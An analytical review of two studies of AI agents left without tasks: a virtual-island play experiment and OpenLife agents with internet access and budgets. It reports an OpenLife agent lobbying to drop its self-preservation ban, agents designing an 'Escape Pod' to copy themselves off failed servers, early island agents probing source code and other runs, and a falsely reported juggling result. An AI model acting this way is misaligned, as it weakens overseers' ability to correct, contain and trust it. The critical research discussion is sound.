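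3. Whenever the agent ended its turn, the program replied, "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do."
4. Five minutes before the hour was up, the program announced the reset and told the agent to update its memory files.

Only the agent's folder survived the reset. It contained two memory files: a record of past events, which the agent could add to but not rewrite, and a file of knowledge and techniques. At the start of each hour, the program put the whole knowledge file into the context, but only a one-line summary of each event. The agent could also keep its own programs in the folder. The loop had no step for requesting a task, unlike the one in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*.

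### Thirteen histories from one starting point

The agents climbed, built towers, laid out patterns on the ground, adapted human sports and experimented with the island's physics. They began identically but soon diverged. Eight of the thirteen reached the top of the Spire, the fastest in its second hour and the slowest in its last. Four built a column of at least ten cubes. Agent 12 never stepped onto a raised platform and spent most of its time arranging cubes into pictures.

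Agent 9 failed to reach the Spire at first because its jump was too short. It then carried the rock up to the neighbouring platform, stacked two cubes there and jumped from the stack. After discovering that the rock could produce more cubes, it spelled "EKO" on the ground with 31 of them. It later threw the ring into the ocean by accident and built a heart as a memorial. When a reset brought the ring back, the agent tried to wear it, but the program blocked it from placing the ring around its own body. So it put the ring where agents reappear after falling off the island, stepped off the edge and came back inside the ring.

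In its 22nd hour, agent 10 wrote a program to juggle two blocks, which reported 50 cycles without a drop. But the run took only 2.4 seconds, and 50 real cycles would have taken at least 130, because a block thrown that hard takes about 2.6 seconds to come down. The program had been grabbing each block again just after releasing it, while the block was still within reach. The agent noticed the contradiction, added a pause, completed ten real cycles in 30.7 seconds and corrected its notes.

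Agent 1 found that a block thrown straight up during a jump reached a height of 32.24, compared with 19.55 for the same throw from a standing position. It suspected that the block takes over some of the body's velocity. If so, a throw made while falling should go less high than a standing throw, even from a raised position. The agent tried this and measured 16.27. The island's code confirms the idea:

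$$\vec{v}_{\text{object}} = s\,\hat{d} + 6\,\hat{y} + 0.35\,\vec{v}_{\text{body}}$$

Here $s$ is the speed of the throw, from 0 to 10, $\hat{d}$ is its direction and $\hat{y}$ points upwards. A block thrown upwards at full speed starts at a speed of 16 if the body is standing, or 19.5 if the body is rising at 10. Height grows with the square of the starting speed, so the block thrown from the rising body goes about 49% further above the point of release.

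Six agents worked out this effect and tested it. The researchers who designed the world had not known about it. They had Codex, running GPT-5.5, write the island's code from a general description, and the model added the velocity term on its own.

### What the prompts asked for

Press reports disagreed about how free the agents were. Phonandroid's *Isolé sur une île virtuelle, un agent IA bâtit des temples* said the agent was left without any instructions, and Digital Trends' *What does an AI agent do when it’s left alone* said the agents had no instructions "on what to do next". Sözcü's *Yapay zekâ ajanını ıssız bir adada 30 saat boyunca tek başına bıraktılar* noted that the opening text encouraged exploration and that some agents needed more prompting to continue. UNN's *AI agents were left alone without any tasks* mentioned a "soul file" that described the agent as naturally curious.

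The researchers' descriptions also differ. In their abstract, Cloos and colleagues describe a minimal instruction that mentions no specific task, reward or activity. In the caption to their first figure, they write that they asked the agent "to be curious and to explore". According to Infobae's *Una IA construyó templos y rituales propios tras pasar 30 horas sola* (2026), Cloos said the team wanted as few constraints as possible. In an interview for ČT24's *AI krabi prozkoumávali svůj virtuální svět. Chovali se jako zvídavé děti*, he said the results show that it is possible to design an agent that is curious and sets its own goals. The word "design" fits the set-up better, because the researchers wrote much of the agent's character.

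Most of that character is in SOUL.md, a disposition file that the agents were told not to modify, unlike some agents on the open internet, which can rewrite theirs. The file includes the lines "You are naturally curious. You get bored easily," and describes the agent as loving to explore and learn new things. The system prompt introduces the agent as "a being living in your world" and instructs it to adopt this persona, keep its folder tidy, and not waste time in an endless exchange with the automatic continuation message. Eko would therefore be acting out of character if it sat still for hours instead of exploring.

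Some of the agents' language comes straight from SOUL.md, which permits swearing and gives "holy shit" as an example. Agent 10 used those words to announce its mistaken juggling record, and another agent used them when it discovered that the rock produces cubes. A reader who saw only the transcripts could easily take this as spontaneous excitement. The file also includes an instruction to stop hedging and commit to opinions, which may have encouraged agent 10 to call its first juggling method "bulletproof" before checking the timing.

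The memory files also contained instructions. In the template for the knowledge file, the researchers suggested labels such as "verified", "mistake" and "hypothesis", and asked the agent to note what would confirm or refute each hypothesis. Infobae quotes Norelli as saying that Eko has a rather scientific attitude, which is what the researchers had asked for in the template. They didn't tell agent 1 to try throwing while falling, so the agent designed that experiment itself, but the habit of writing down hypotheses and testing them may owe a lot to the template.

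The island's design also suggests activities. Every observation lists the platforms by name, including Spire, Peak, TowerBase, SteppingStone and LowStep. These names almost describe a climbing route, so an agent that sets out for the top needn't have a special interest in heights. Infobae reports that the researchers deliberately put the top of the Spire out of reach. They also supplied cubes and a ring, which can serve as balls and a hoop for basketball.

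The scaffold also removed a possible subject, the experiment itself, by running the agents in a sandbox (a sealed-off part of the computer). In early runs without one, some agents read the island's source code or found other runs and started interacting with them. Some also inferred from the folders around them that they were in an experiment, and wrote notes about what the researchers might be testing. The researchers treated this as a problem and sealed the agents off. Szeider's Opus agents spent whole runs on their own nature, so the small amount of self-study on the island may be due more to the sandbox, which hid the evidence of the experiment, than to Opus 4.7.

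### Five runs without the disposition file

To test how much depended on the persona, Cloos and colleagues ran five more agents without SOUL.md and with a much shorter system prompt. These agents also used Claude Code with Opus 4.7, and each had 30 hours.

| | Main 13 runs | Five reduced runs |
|---|---|---|
| SOUL.md | Curious, easily bored, strong opinions | Removed |
| Added system prompt | A name, a persona to adopt, advice on files and on the continuation message | The folder's location, the fact that it persists, and how to fetch the list of commands |
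| Templates in the memory files | Present | Present |
| "Begin", the continuation message and the reset warning | Present | Present |
| Island and hourly reset | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The researchers then had Claude Opus 4.7 read each agent's final memory files and check them against a list of 16 activities and four techniques. They saw no clear difference in the range of activities between these runs and the main ones. Opus 4.7 therefore doesn't seem to need to be told explicitly that it is curious to take up many different activities on this island.

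The ablation changed the disposition file and the system prompt together, so it could not have shown which one was responsible for a change in behaviour. The behaviour apparently didn't change, which makes this less of a problem, but two opposite effects could still have cancelled out. For instance, the full system prompt contains repeated instructions to look after files, which takes time away from the island. Without SOUL.md and those instructions, the agent might have been less inclined to explore but had more time to do so.

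Five runs can also miss a large change. Eight of the 13 main agents (62%) reached the Spire. If only one of the five reduced agents (20%) had done so, the difference could easily have been chance. With nine ascents spread at random among the 18 runs, the reduced group would include at most one of them about once in seven tries. Only a complete absence of ascents in the reduced group would have stood out, since that would happen by chance about once in 34 tries. "No clear difference" is thus compatible with a considerable effect on any single activity.

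The measure also doesn't reflect how often an agent did something, so an agent that bowled once in 30 hours gets the same mark for bowling as one that bowled every day. The researchers published timelines for the reduced runs, but no comparison of how long the agents with and without SOUL.md spent on each activity, how often they rested or how they wrote. They also derived the list of activities from recordings of Eko, so most of what an agent with quite different interests did would have fallen under "Other".

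Even the reduced runs contained plenty of instruction. The agents still found a file headed "What I Know and I Can Do", in which the researchers asked for techniques and hypotheses, and they still received a request to continue every time they stopped. A stricter test would replace the memory templates with blank files and the continuation message with a neutral one, such as the current time, making one change at a time.

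### The same island with other models

Cloos and colleagues also ran five agents with GPT-5.5 and five with Kimi K2.6, all with the same island, the full system prompt and SOUL.md. The table shows how many episodes of play a judge model found in their transcripts and memory files.

| Model | Coding tool | Runs | Episodes of play | Episodes per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 13 | 495 | 38.1 |
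| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 5 | 75 | 15.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Kimi Code | 5 | 112 | 22.4 |

The GPT-5.5 and Kimi agents took up a much narrower range of activities than the Claude agents. Only one GPT-5.5 agent recorded building a tower. No Kimi agent recorded a pattern on the ground, and only one of the ten recorded reaching the Spire. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more of their time working on their files or resting than acting on the island.

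All three models had the same disposition file, SOUL.md, so the file alone can't explain Eko's variety. Together with the ablation, this suggests that SOUL.md is neither necessary nor sufficient for a broad range of activities, and that something else in the Claude agents matters more. It could be the model or the coding tool, because each model ran in its own vendor's tool. The same was very probably true in Ou's comparison of Claude and Codex.

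The GPT-5.5 agents' attention to their files has a precedent in Szeider's scaffold, where GPT-5 and o3 turned every run into a project. The island's system prompt includes a request to keep the agent's folder clean and well organised, and a model with a strong habit of working on projects may find more to do in that request than in a pile of cubes. Such an agent looks passive in the labels because all work on files counts as "workspace activity", as even writing a program for the Game of Life would have.

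A comparison within the Claude family is less affected by the tool. Thirteen agents with Claude Haiku 4.5 and thirteen with Claude Sonnet 4.5 spent ten hours on the island. Claude Opus 5 then rated how playful their activities were, along with those from the first ten hours of the Opus 4.7 runs, without knowing which model was which. Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high as Haiku on every measure, with Sonnet in between. The scores are sums over all the episodes the judge found, so an agent that did more would also have scored higher. Still, the same instruction to be curious produced very different amounts of play across the three Claude models.

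### What the notes changed

After the 30 hours, the researchers assigned the agents goals and compared them with 13 new agents that had the same model and prompts but empty memory files. Each agent had one hour per goal. The experienced agents put an average of 10.3 objects on top of the Spire, compared with 3.5 for the new ones. When the goal was to build as many five-block towers as possible, eight of the 13 experienced agents built more than two, but only two of the new agents did. More than half of the new agents failed to throw a block onto the Spire from the ground, but only three of the experienced ones did.

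The model's weights were the same in both groups, so the difference must come from the files. To find out which notes mattered, the researchers erased every mention of a single piece of knowledge from one agent's memory, then ran the original and edited versions five times on each goal.

Agent 2 knew how to make cubes with the rock. The island starts with twelve cubes, enough for two five-block towers. The agent typically built six towers with its notes intact, but two without its notes about the rock. Its results on the other three goals did not change.

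Agent 7 had written that placing blocks was unreliable and that throwing them was the way to build towers. This was false, and erasing it improved the agent's results when the goal was a single tall tower. The project's website, *Is this Machine Playing?*, calls such beliefs superstitions.

After losing its notes on how to throw while jumping, Agent 1 took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to land a block on the Spire. But it placed more objects there when that was the goal, probably because it went back to carrying them up by hand, which is slower but more reliable. A correct note can therefore hurt performance by leading an agent to use a technique that doesn't suit its goal.

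These edits are much stronger evidence than a comparison of transcripts, because the researchers changed only the text. But each edit concerns one agent that the researchers selected. The five repetitions show how that agent's memory works, but they don't show how often a similar edit would affect other agents.

These results don't show that play was the best way to learn, or even that play was what helped. The new agents had no experience of the island, and thirty hours of assigned exercises or systematic surveying might have produced equally useful notes. In his interview with ČT24, Cloos went further and called the improvement causal evidence that Eko's play shares some underlying mechanisms with human and animal play. But in the study, he and his colleagues say they did not identify the internal mechanisms behind the behaviour. The edits show that written knowledge affects later performance,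 which would be true of notes from any source.

### How one false note closed off part of the island

Agent 12 never reached a platform because it never recorded how to. An agent has to jump and then move while in the air, which the other twelve agents all recorded. Agent 12 instead noted, under the label "verified", that jumping lifts it about two centimetres. It later added that climbing is "a dead end" and that it shouldn't waste time trying.

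The scaffold gave this note a lot of influence. The program copied the knowledge file into the context at the start of every hour, and the template defines "verified" as something the agent has tested and can trust. The template also includes an instruction to correct a belief as soon as it turns out to be wrong, but an agent that has decided not to jump no longer collects the evidence that would disprove its belief.

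A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose an agent writes down a false belief in its first hour, and in each later hour it has a probability $q$ of trying the action again and finding the mistake. The chance that the belief survives the remaining 29 hours is

$$(1-q)^{29}$$

If $q$ is 20%, a false belief has a 0.15% chance of surviving. If a note that advises against trying lowers $q$ to 5%, that chance rises to 23%. About three of 13 agents with such a note would then keep the false belief to the end.

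Other agents did correct their notes. Agent 9 had recorded as a fact that the rock can't be placed, but it tried again from a greater height and succeeded, which is how it got onto the Spire. Agent 1 once decided to watch the island for a while and noticed that the simulation's clock ran at about a tenth of the speed in its notes. It then rechecked several other measurements that it had marked as verified. Agent 12 may have differed from these agents mostly because of chance at the start, the effects of which the file made permanent.

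With climbing ruled out, agent 12 settled on pictures. It made a new figure in each of 25 consecutive hours, including an anchor, a butterfly and a sailboat. At the start of an hour, it read its list of past figures and chose one that was missing. The list served as a record of what not to repeat, much like the memory file of the Qwen agent that wrote small programs, but it also kept the agent making pictures. The other agents had the same model and prompts, so Opus 4.7 alone can't explain the specialisation, though someone who saw only those 25 hours would probably conclude that the agent loved drawing.

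No one has tested this explanation directly. The researchers edited the memories of agents 1, 2 and 7 and measured their performance on assigned goals. They could have erased the remark about climbing from agent 12's notes, given it no goal and watched whether it climbed. That experiment would show whether a note changes what an agent chooses to do in its free time.

### A loop without an exit

At times the agents did nothing. After building a spiral galaxy in its 17th hour, agent 9 wrote "Resting on the edge of my galaxy" and then replied to several continuation messages in a row with just a dot. Cloos and colleagues call these periods resting because the agents often described them as deliberate breaks.

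A reply of a single dot is hard to interpret. The agent may have been resting in character, or it may have had nothing left to do and given the shortest reply available, like the models that exchanged emoji when they couldn't end a conversation. It had no command for ending the session, since "stop" only halts the body. The system prompt had also warned it against wasting time in a loop with the automatic message, which may be why it kept its reply so short.

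The researchers treat a period of dots as rest when it appears in a timeline, but as a malfunction when it lasts too long. They report that without resets the agent became less active after a few hours and often fell into "idling loops", and that they introduced the hourly reset partly to prevent this. In their conclusion, they stress that Eko did not simply wait or repeat a single behaviour. This is accurate for the runs they report, but they had already changed the scaffold to make waiting less likely, and they did not include a group of agents without resets.

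The timelines probably also understate how often the agents paused. The labelling instructions require every activity to last at least five minutes and merge anything shorter into the activities around it, so a two-minute string of dots between building two towers is labelled as building.

Cloos and colleagues write that the model frequently signalled that it was finished and waited for a message. Developers train chat models to finish their answer and hand over to the user, so this isn't necessarily a wish to stop. Still, some of the activities in the study happened only because the program prompted the model to continue. In its fifth hour, agent 1 twice declared its session finished before it announced a new goal and moved all twelve cubes onto a platform as a "block garden". Agent 10 had apparently also concluded its session before it started the 50-cycle juggling test, which the researchers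 discuss at length as an example of play.

One of the new agents shows the same effect during an assigned goal. It built two five-block towers, worked out that twelve cubes don't allow a third, and reported that it had met the goal. The hour wasn't over, so it carried on, climbed a small plateau for fun and brought the rock down. It then discovered that the rock makes cubes and went on to build five towers. If the scaffold had ended the run at the agent's first report, it would have recorded only two towers.

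These cases show that continuation messages can lead to discoveries that an agent would otherwise miss. Because Eko received such messages, its 30 hours of activity don't show how long it would have continued without them. Kozachek and Srivastava's agents could end their runs, and Sonnet 4 often did so after reading each file once. A comparable test on the island would need only an added command for ending the session and a prompt that neither recommends nor discourages using it. The time until an agent used the command would measure how long it finds something to do.

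### Is it play?

The researchers base their case on four signs of play from older work on humans and animals. Eko makes up rules and challenges that nothing in the world requires, as when agent 1 tried to circle its own monument by hopping between blocks without touching the ground. It returns to activities in new forms. It treats objects as something else, so that a ring becomes a hoop or a necklace. And it pursues goals for the sake of the activity, dropping or changing them along the way.

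This definition is behavioural, and Cloos and colleagues explicitly leave open whether Eko experiences enjoyment or fun. They argue that the agents can't just be replaying examples from training, because the island was new to them and they learned things there that later helped them.

Eunice Yiu, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, found the behaviour striking but wanted more evidence about the cognitive processes behind it, according to Infobae's *MIT descubre que los agentes de IA sin tareas asignadas* (2026), which cites an interview in MIT Technology Review. In UNN's account of the same interview, she argues that the models may really be playing, but that the study doesn't establish it.

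Her doubt is reasonable even if the agents did learn. An agent has to interact with the island to find out how high a jump goes, but it can decide to build a Stonehenge, bowl at ten pins or lay out Orion without doing so, because a model can know from its training that people do such things when they have blocks and time. An agent could therefore learn from its surroundings and still choose its activities based on a familiar idea of how a curious character behaves. The researchers' argument rules out pure replay, but not this combination.

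Some of the signs are also easier to meet in this scaffold than elsewhere. In cataloguing episodes, the judge model could count a new goal that an agent set itself as a self-made challenge. In a run without a task, every goal comes from the agent, so any active agent will collect such episodes. The hourly reset removed everything the agents had built but not their notes, which makes it natural to build the same kind of thing again with a variation. Changing a goal can be playful or a sensible response to failure. When agent 1 couldn't place the ring on the Spire, it tried a lower platform and then a third one, and the judge counted this as a goal held lightly.

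Make-believe is harder to attribute to the loop, because nothing in the reset or the messages contains an instruction to pretend. Infobae describes how agent 3, after its tower collapsed, arranged three of the fallen blocks and named the result "Hubris". The persona's wit, strong opinions and opening line that the agent is "becoming someone" could well encourage such play. The runs without SOUL.md could help test this, but the catalogue of 682 episodes covers only the 13 main Claude runs and those with GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6, not the five reduced runs. The ablation therefore supports the claim that Opus 4.7 stays active in many ways without the persona, but those five transcripts would need the same search to show whether it also plays without it.

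## Agents on the open internet

While Cloos and colleagues confined their agents to the island, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026), in *OpenLife*, gave six agents internet access, accounts on public websites, a way to handle payments and a budget. They ran the agents for about twelve weeks from late March 2026. The agents had no assigned task, but each was supposed to earn its running costs or eventually stop.

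The researchers work in artificial life, a field that studies living things by trying to build systems that behave like them. They report that the agents became more active on their own initiative and more distinct from one another. But during the same weeks the researchers rewrote the agents' prompt, changed the budget and kept adding tools, often at an agent's request. This makes it hard to tell what caused the changes in behaviour.

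The agents sami and uro ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and liv and ne ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro. An agent named me used GPT-5.4, and nyx used Gemma 4 26B on a local computer. The agents produced a lot of work that nobody had directly assigned. For example, sami wrote essays and a browser game, uro composed more than a thousand pieces of music, and liv turned artificial life models into animations made of text characters. A seventh agent, kei, had the separate job of changing code and settings under human oversight.

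### OpenClaw, the assistant underneath

The team built OpenLife on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that Scientific American's *OpenClaw* describes as a digital assistant that can install software and make calls. OpenClaw spread quickly, and Willison (2026) noted that it had 196,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub less than three months after its developers saved its first code in November 2025.

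OpenClaw connects a language model to chat apps and tools. The model runs when a person sends a message or when a timer called the heartbeat goes off. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the default interval is 30 minutes, or an hour with some kinds of Anthropic login.

OpenClaw stores the agent's character and memories in text files. *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a guide by Bau Lab at Northeastern University, lists the main ones. SOUL.md describes the agent's character, AGENTS.md contains rules such as when to stay quiet, and MEMORY.md holds long-term notes. The agent can edit all of them, so unlike Eko, it can rewrite its own disposition file and start its next session from the new version.

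OpenClaw's system prompt presents the agent as an assistant. Its opening line, "You are a personal assistant running inside OpenClaw", is fixed in the program's code, according to *OpenClaw system prompt定义*, a developer's copy of the text. Masumori and colleagues quote a safety clause that begins "You have no independent goals" and forbids self-preservation, replication, acquiring resources and seeking power. OpenClaw's documentation calls the safety text advisory because it guides the model but can't enforce anything. By default, the agent stays silent when it has nothing to do.

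Giving an agent an assistant's role may not be enough to keep it passive. Mira, an agent at the Bau Lab that introduces itself as a researcher's assistant, emailed everyone in the lab unprompted before anyone told it to stop. This is only an anecdote, because the lab may have changed other parts of Mira's prompt.

### A heartbeat that used up the budget

The first agent started on 27 March with the instruction "Live freely", according to sami openlife's *$600 to Live* (2026), a post that the agent published after three days. The team had set the agent to wake every five minutes. Each time it woke during the night, it read its diary, found nothing to do, wrote that it was going back to sleep and shut down. More than 40 of these wake-ups used 85 cents of its one-dollar daily budget.

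If $m$ is the number of minutes between heartbeats and $c$ the cost of one wake-up, an idle agent costs

$$\text{daily cost} = \frac{1440}{m} \times c$$

Here $c$ was about two cents. An agent that woke every five minutes around the clock would wake 288 times a day and spend about six dollars on waking alone, so its daily budget of one dollar would run out in about four hours. At OpenClaw's default interval of 30 minutes, waking costs about one dollar a day. An agent with the five-minute interval can afford to do little except wake up, whatever its model would otherwise do.

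On the third day, the team lengthened the interval to 24 hours and let the agent set its own alarms. The agent then named itself sami, from a Japanese word for waking. It also rewrote its SOUL.md, which had described an excellent assistant, and ended the new text with a greeting to its next self. Masumori and colleagues took this as evidence that a crisis in the conditions an agent needs to survive can reorganise how it describes itself.

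That is possible, but the agent's post mentions two other events on the same day. A human pointed out that "openlife" was the name of the framework and asked whether the agent wanted a name of its own. The human also told it that it had 600 dollars for thirty days and would then have to earn its living or die. Either event could have led to a new self-description even if the heartbeat had caused no trouble. It would help to know whether agents that never had a five-minute heartbeat also rewrote their files, but Masumori and colleagues describe this episode only for sami.

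The agent also used the timer as a subject. sami's first creation was a program that simulates starting with no memory and reading files. An early post, *I Die Every 30 Minutes* (sami openlife), is about sessions that end and start again on a timer, and in sami's game the player has to set alarms or die permanently. Kimi K2 drew clock faces when its only input was a countdown, and sami's interest in waking and dying may likewise come from its timer.

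People influenced the choice of subject too. According to sami openlife's *Week 1* (2026), someone told the agent on its sixth day to stop writing news summaries and write about itself. The resulting post got more than 200 views, while its news articles had got three at most. The agent concluded that it should write about its own experience. Szeider's agents turned to the same subject without such advice or readers, so sami might have too, but its blog is poor evidence that it would have.

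### The prompt change of late April

Masumori and colleagues sorted about 10,500 messages that the agents had posted on Discord, a chat service, by what had come before them. In the first weeks, nearly all were reactions to a person or, as more agents joined, to another agent. The agents rarely started anything themselves, so in late April the team changed the prompt:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
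| Role | Personal assistant | "artificial life, living in the real world" |
| Independent goals | Denied, with a ban on self-preservation and three other aims | Clause removed |
| Behaviour when idle | Stay silent | Default removed or reversed |
| Labels in the transcripts the agent reads | Assistant and User | Self and Other |

Masumori and colleagues also merged the separate sessions for each chat channel into one continuous record. Self-initiated messages then rose steeply and came to dominate what the agents posted. The paper shows this in a chart but doesn't state the rates before and after.

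They write that the new framing plausibly drove much of the shift, and that they can't cleanly separate its effect from emergence, meaning behaviour that develops through the agent's own history and surroundings. An agent would start more conversations if it had gradually developed interests of its own, or if it had just read that it was a living being. The prompt was also only one of several changes to the system, and no unchanged copy ran alongside for comparison.

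Some of the effect could be mechanical. Suppose an agent wakes up, finds no new messages and has a passing thought about music. If the default is silence, it writes nothing, but otherwise it may post the thought, which adds a self-initiated message to the chart even though the agent's interests haven't changed.

The new labels could work similarly. An assistant normally speaks after a user, but in a transcript between Self and Other, either side can speak first. Kwon and Zou found that removing the chat template changed what models wrote, so a conversation's format can matter even when nobody mentions it. But they removed the template, whereas Masumori and colleagues relabelled the record that their agents read back.

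This result is compatible with the island experiment, where removing SOUL.md made no clear difference to the range of activities. SOUL.md encouraged activity, while OpenClaw's default text discouraged it, and Eko still received a request to continue whenever it stopped. The team could have tested what mattered in OpenLife by removing the default of silence from one agent and changing only the role of another.

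### An earlier edit to sami's prompt

In its own account, *My System Prompt Said 'Don't Try to Survive.'*, the agent sami openlife dates a similar change to a month earlier. It writes that a human showed it its system prompt on its fifth day, 31 March, and asked what should change. It recommended dropping the word "assistant" and the bans on self-preservation and acquiring resources, but keeping the bans on replication and seeking power. The two edited the prompt together that day.

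Both accounts could be true if the team first edited sami's prompt and later removed the whole clause for every agent. In that case, one agent already had a partly edited prompt in the weeks before the late-April change, so the chart doesn't cleanly compare behavior before and after it. The agent may also have got details wrong. It later wrote that it couldn't change its 30-minute heartbeat, although Masumori and colleagues say the agents can rewrite that setting. *Conversable Complexity* (2026), a paper on language agents as artificial life, recommends checking such self-reports against other evidence.

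Before the edit, sami had by its own count set 47 alarms, published 21 articles and applied to platforms that pay for small programming jobs, although its prompt forbade self-preservation and acquiring resources. It argued that a budget, a schedule and earning goals had already built self-preservation into its design. This seems right, and it suggests that the agents had goals before late April. The Discord chart doesn't count articles or job applications, so the default prompt may have suppressed unprompted chat much more than unprompted work.

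Masumori and colleagues report that they have not so far seen the agents pursue harmful escalation, seize resources or try to escape containment. They add that this does not guarantee safety, because humans meter the agents' resources and can halt any of them. The agents did design an "Escape Pod" protocol, in which the other agents confirm by consensus that an agent's server has failed, and an encrypted copy of that agent may then move elsewhere. The researchers describe this as mutual aid, but it is also a plan for self-preservation, which the default prompt had forbidden.

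### How the budget shaped activity

In OpenLife, every call to the model reduces the agent's balance, and an agent that runs out of money stops. Masumori and colleagues call this a metabolism, because it makes some actions good or bad for the agent's continued existence. The starting balance was 600 dollars, and no agent earned enough to support itself before that money ran out. In mid-June, a stranger bought sami's book of essays for five dollars, which was the first income an agent earned outside any assigned task.

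From 9 May, the team kept the agents running with a basic income of 15 dollars a day, so the book sale paid for about eight hours. Total messages fell after the change, while the self-initiated share stayed high. When sami overspends, it stops until seven in the morning, Tokyo time, as samiopenlife explains in *What $15 a Day Buys You*. The drop in messages therefore doesn't mean that the agents had less to say.

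The allowance also changed the agents' incentives. Under the original rules, every dollar an agent spent brought it closer to permanent shutdown. Afterwards, an agent that overspent lost at most the rest of the day, and it no longer had to earn money to survive. An agent that kept looking for income after 9 May may have done so because its memory files were still full of plans for making money. When the researchers grouped sami's memories by theme, one group was "Monetization Dead Ends".

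Prices can favour one kind of activity over another. In samiopenlife's *Infrastructure That Persists*, the agent explains that it came to see the things it built as infrastructure because its sessions are expensive, while a server costs only a few dollars a month and keeps running between them. An agent's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, as Szeider showed with a placebo tool, but the difference in cost is real and would give any agent trying to save money the same reason to build things that run on a server. Someone who saw only sami's websites might conclude that Claude likes building them and overlook the possible effect of price.

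Masumori and colleagues found that the agents were much worse at supporting themselves than at doing assigned work. They attribute this partly to a lack of opportunities, since websites use phone checks and CAPTCHAs to keep automated users out, and partly to the agents themselves, which solve assigned problems well but are markedly weaker at finding problems whose solution would keep them running. An agent with a budget can therefore have a reason to look for work and still be bad at finding it.

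### Tools added at the agents' request

None of Szeider's 18 agents asked for more capabilities, but OpenLife's agents often did, and the team added many of the tools they wanted. In its first week, sami studied its own source code and proposed fixes for three design patterns that it thought were making it passive, and kei made the fixes within the hour.

The scaffolds may explain the difference more than the models do. Szeider's prompt presented the set-up as complete, whereas OpenLife has a background process, Developer, that builds missing tools or prompts a human to supply what it can't build. Agents in OpenLife have good reason to make requests, because their requests get results.

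These requests make the records harder to interpret. If an agent asks for changes to make it less passive and the team makes them, its later activity reflects both its original request and the new scaffold. The logs alone can't show how much each contributed, because the agent's behaviour caused the change in the scaffold.

Some of the added processes also suggest things to do. One, called Affordance, lists possible actions based on the agent's memory and surroundings, and another prompts it with a reflective question. The loop in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* prompted Qwen3-4B for a task at the start of every run, and an agent that picks an item from a list gets similar help. Masumori and colleagues say that activity and self-maintenance became better balanced as such processes matured. They also propose adding an upper layer that sets goals and passes concrete tasks to the model beneath it.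 Such an agent would look more purposeful, but the added purpose would come largely from the scaffold.

### What the agents could learn about the project

Masumori and colleagues didn't hide their experiment from the agents, whereas the island study did so with a sandbox. They state that they never described the project in the agents' prompts as an open-world artificial life experiment. From late April, though, the prompt did describe each agent as artificial life, and left out only that it was part of an experiment.

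sami had met the idea well before then. By its own account, the first code it ever read was for neural cellular automata, which it described as self-repairing digital organisms. On its third day, it received an official birthday of 8 August 1987, which it believed to be the date of the first conference on artificial life. Later it became a participant in the research. In samiopenlife's *What It's Like to Read a Paper About Yourself* (2026), it describes checking the draft of a study in which it was both a subject and one of six authors. The study asked six agents nine open questions about themselves, according to samiopenlife's *What It's Like to Be Told Good News* (2026).

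Masumori and colleagues accept that this exposure may have prompted some of the agents' self-reflection. It may also have affected what the agents made. Claude's choice of the Game of Life in Ou's empty folder was striking because nothing there suggested it. Artificial life models are a less surprising subject for liv's animations, since the people around it study them.

Strangers could also influence the agents, because text from the internet entered the agents' context alongside their instructions. sami built its game largely because a reader asked for one in a comment. liv accepted an API key (a password that lets programs use a service) from an unsolicited email and ran a command with it before checking who had sent the email. Afterwards, the agents began to record how much they trusted each contact. Both the mistakes and the caution came from exposure to the open internet, which agents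 in a sealed scaffold don't have.

### What counts as spontaneous

For their chart of self-initiated activity, Masumori and colleagues counted a message as a reaction if someone had written within the preceding 15 minutes, and otherwise as spontaneous. If the chat has been quiet, a message triggered by an agent's heartbeat therefore counts as spontaneous. So does a late reply, for example when an agent reaches its spending limit in the evening and answers a question after the morning reset.

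In samiopenlife's *The Gap Between Trigger and Response*, the agent says that in 111 days it never began writing without a trigger, such as a heartbeat, a message or an event. It argues that its autonomy lies in what it does after the trigger. This is reasonable, but the 15-minute rule measures only how long the chat was quiet before the message, not what the agent did afterward.

The rule also makes the result depend on how busy the chat is. Suppose an agent posts at moments that have nothing to do with anyone else's messages, and those arrive at random at an average of $\lambda$ per hour. The chance that none arrived in the quarter of an hour before its post is

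$$P(\text{spontaneous}) = e^{-\lambda/4}$$

With six messages an hour, close to the average for the six agents together, only 22% of the agent's posts would count as spontaneous, compared with 78% with one message an hour. These percentages are only illustrative because real chat comes in bursts, but they show that the same behaviour can look very different in a busy week and a quiet one.

If the chat became busier in late April, the rule would have made posts look less spontaneous, so it can't explain the rise. But the chat became quieter after 9 May, and the rule alone could have kept the spontaneous share high. The share also doesn't measure how much the agents did. If they went from 160 spontaneous messages out of 200 a day to 64 out of 80, the share would stay at 80% even though they were starting far fewer conversations.

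A better measure would record what started each call to the model. Researchers could then separate replies, heartbeats, alarms the agent set for itself, and suggestions from background processes. An alarm an agent sets on Monday to finish a song on Tuesday is better evidence of initiative than a remark it makes because a timer went off.

### Six individuals or four models?

Masumori and colleagues also tested whether the agents had become distinguishable. They separated the agents' solitary output, meaning text that an agent wrote without an incoming message, from the Discord messages. As Ko and Geiping did with debates, they converted each text into a list of numbers that reflects its content, and then calculated a silhouette score. For each text, let $a$ be its average distance from the same agent's other texts and $b$ its average distance from those of the nearest other agent. The score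 is

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

An agent's score is close to 1 if its texts form a tight group of their own and close to 0 if they overlap with another agent's. For texts the agents wrote alone, the average score rose from near zero in early April to a peak in mid-May, then settled well above its starting level. For Discord conversations, it stayed near zero. The researchers conclude that the agents' individuality showed in what they wrote alone, while in chat they converged on a shared way of writing.

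But the six agents ran on only four models, so an average score above zero doesn't establish that there were six individuals. Suppose that only the model mattered. sami's texts would then be as close to uro's as to each other, which gives both agents a score of zero, and the same would be true of liv and ne. The agents me and nyx each had a model to themselves and might score 0.3. With equal amounts of text, the average would be

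$$\frac{0+0+0+0+0.3+0.3}{6} = 0.1$$

The result would be positive even though four of the six agents were each indistinguishable from its partner. Masumori and colleagues don't report separate scores for the two pairs.

The rise over time is some evidence that the models aren't the only explanation, since a difference between models should be there from the start. But more agents joined during the run, which changed the comparison. OpenClaw's assistant prompt may also have made all the models write alike until the team removed it.

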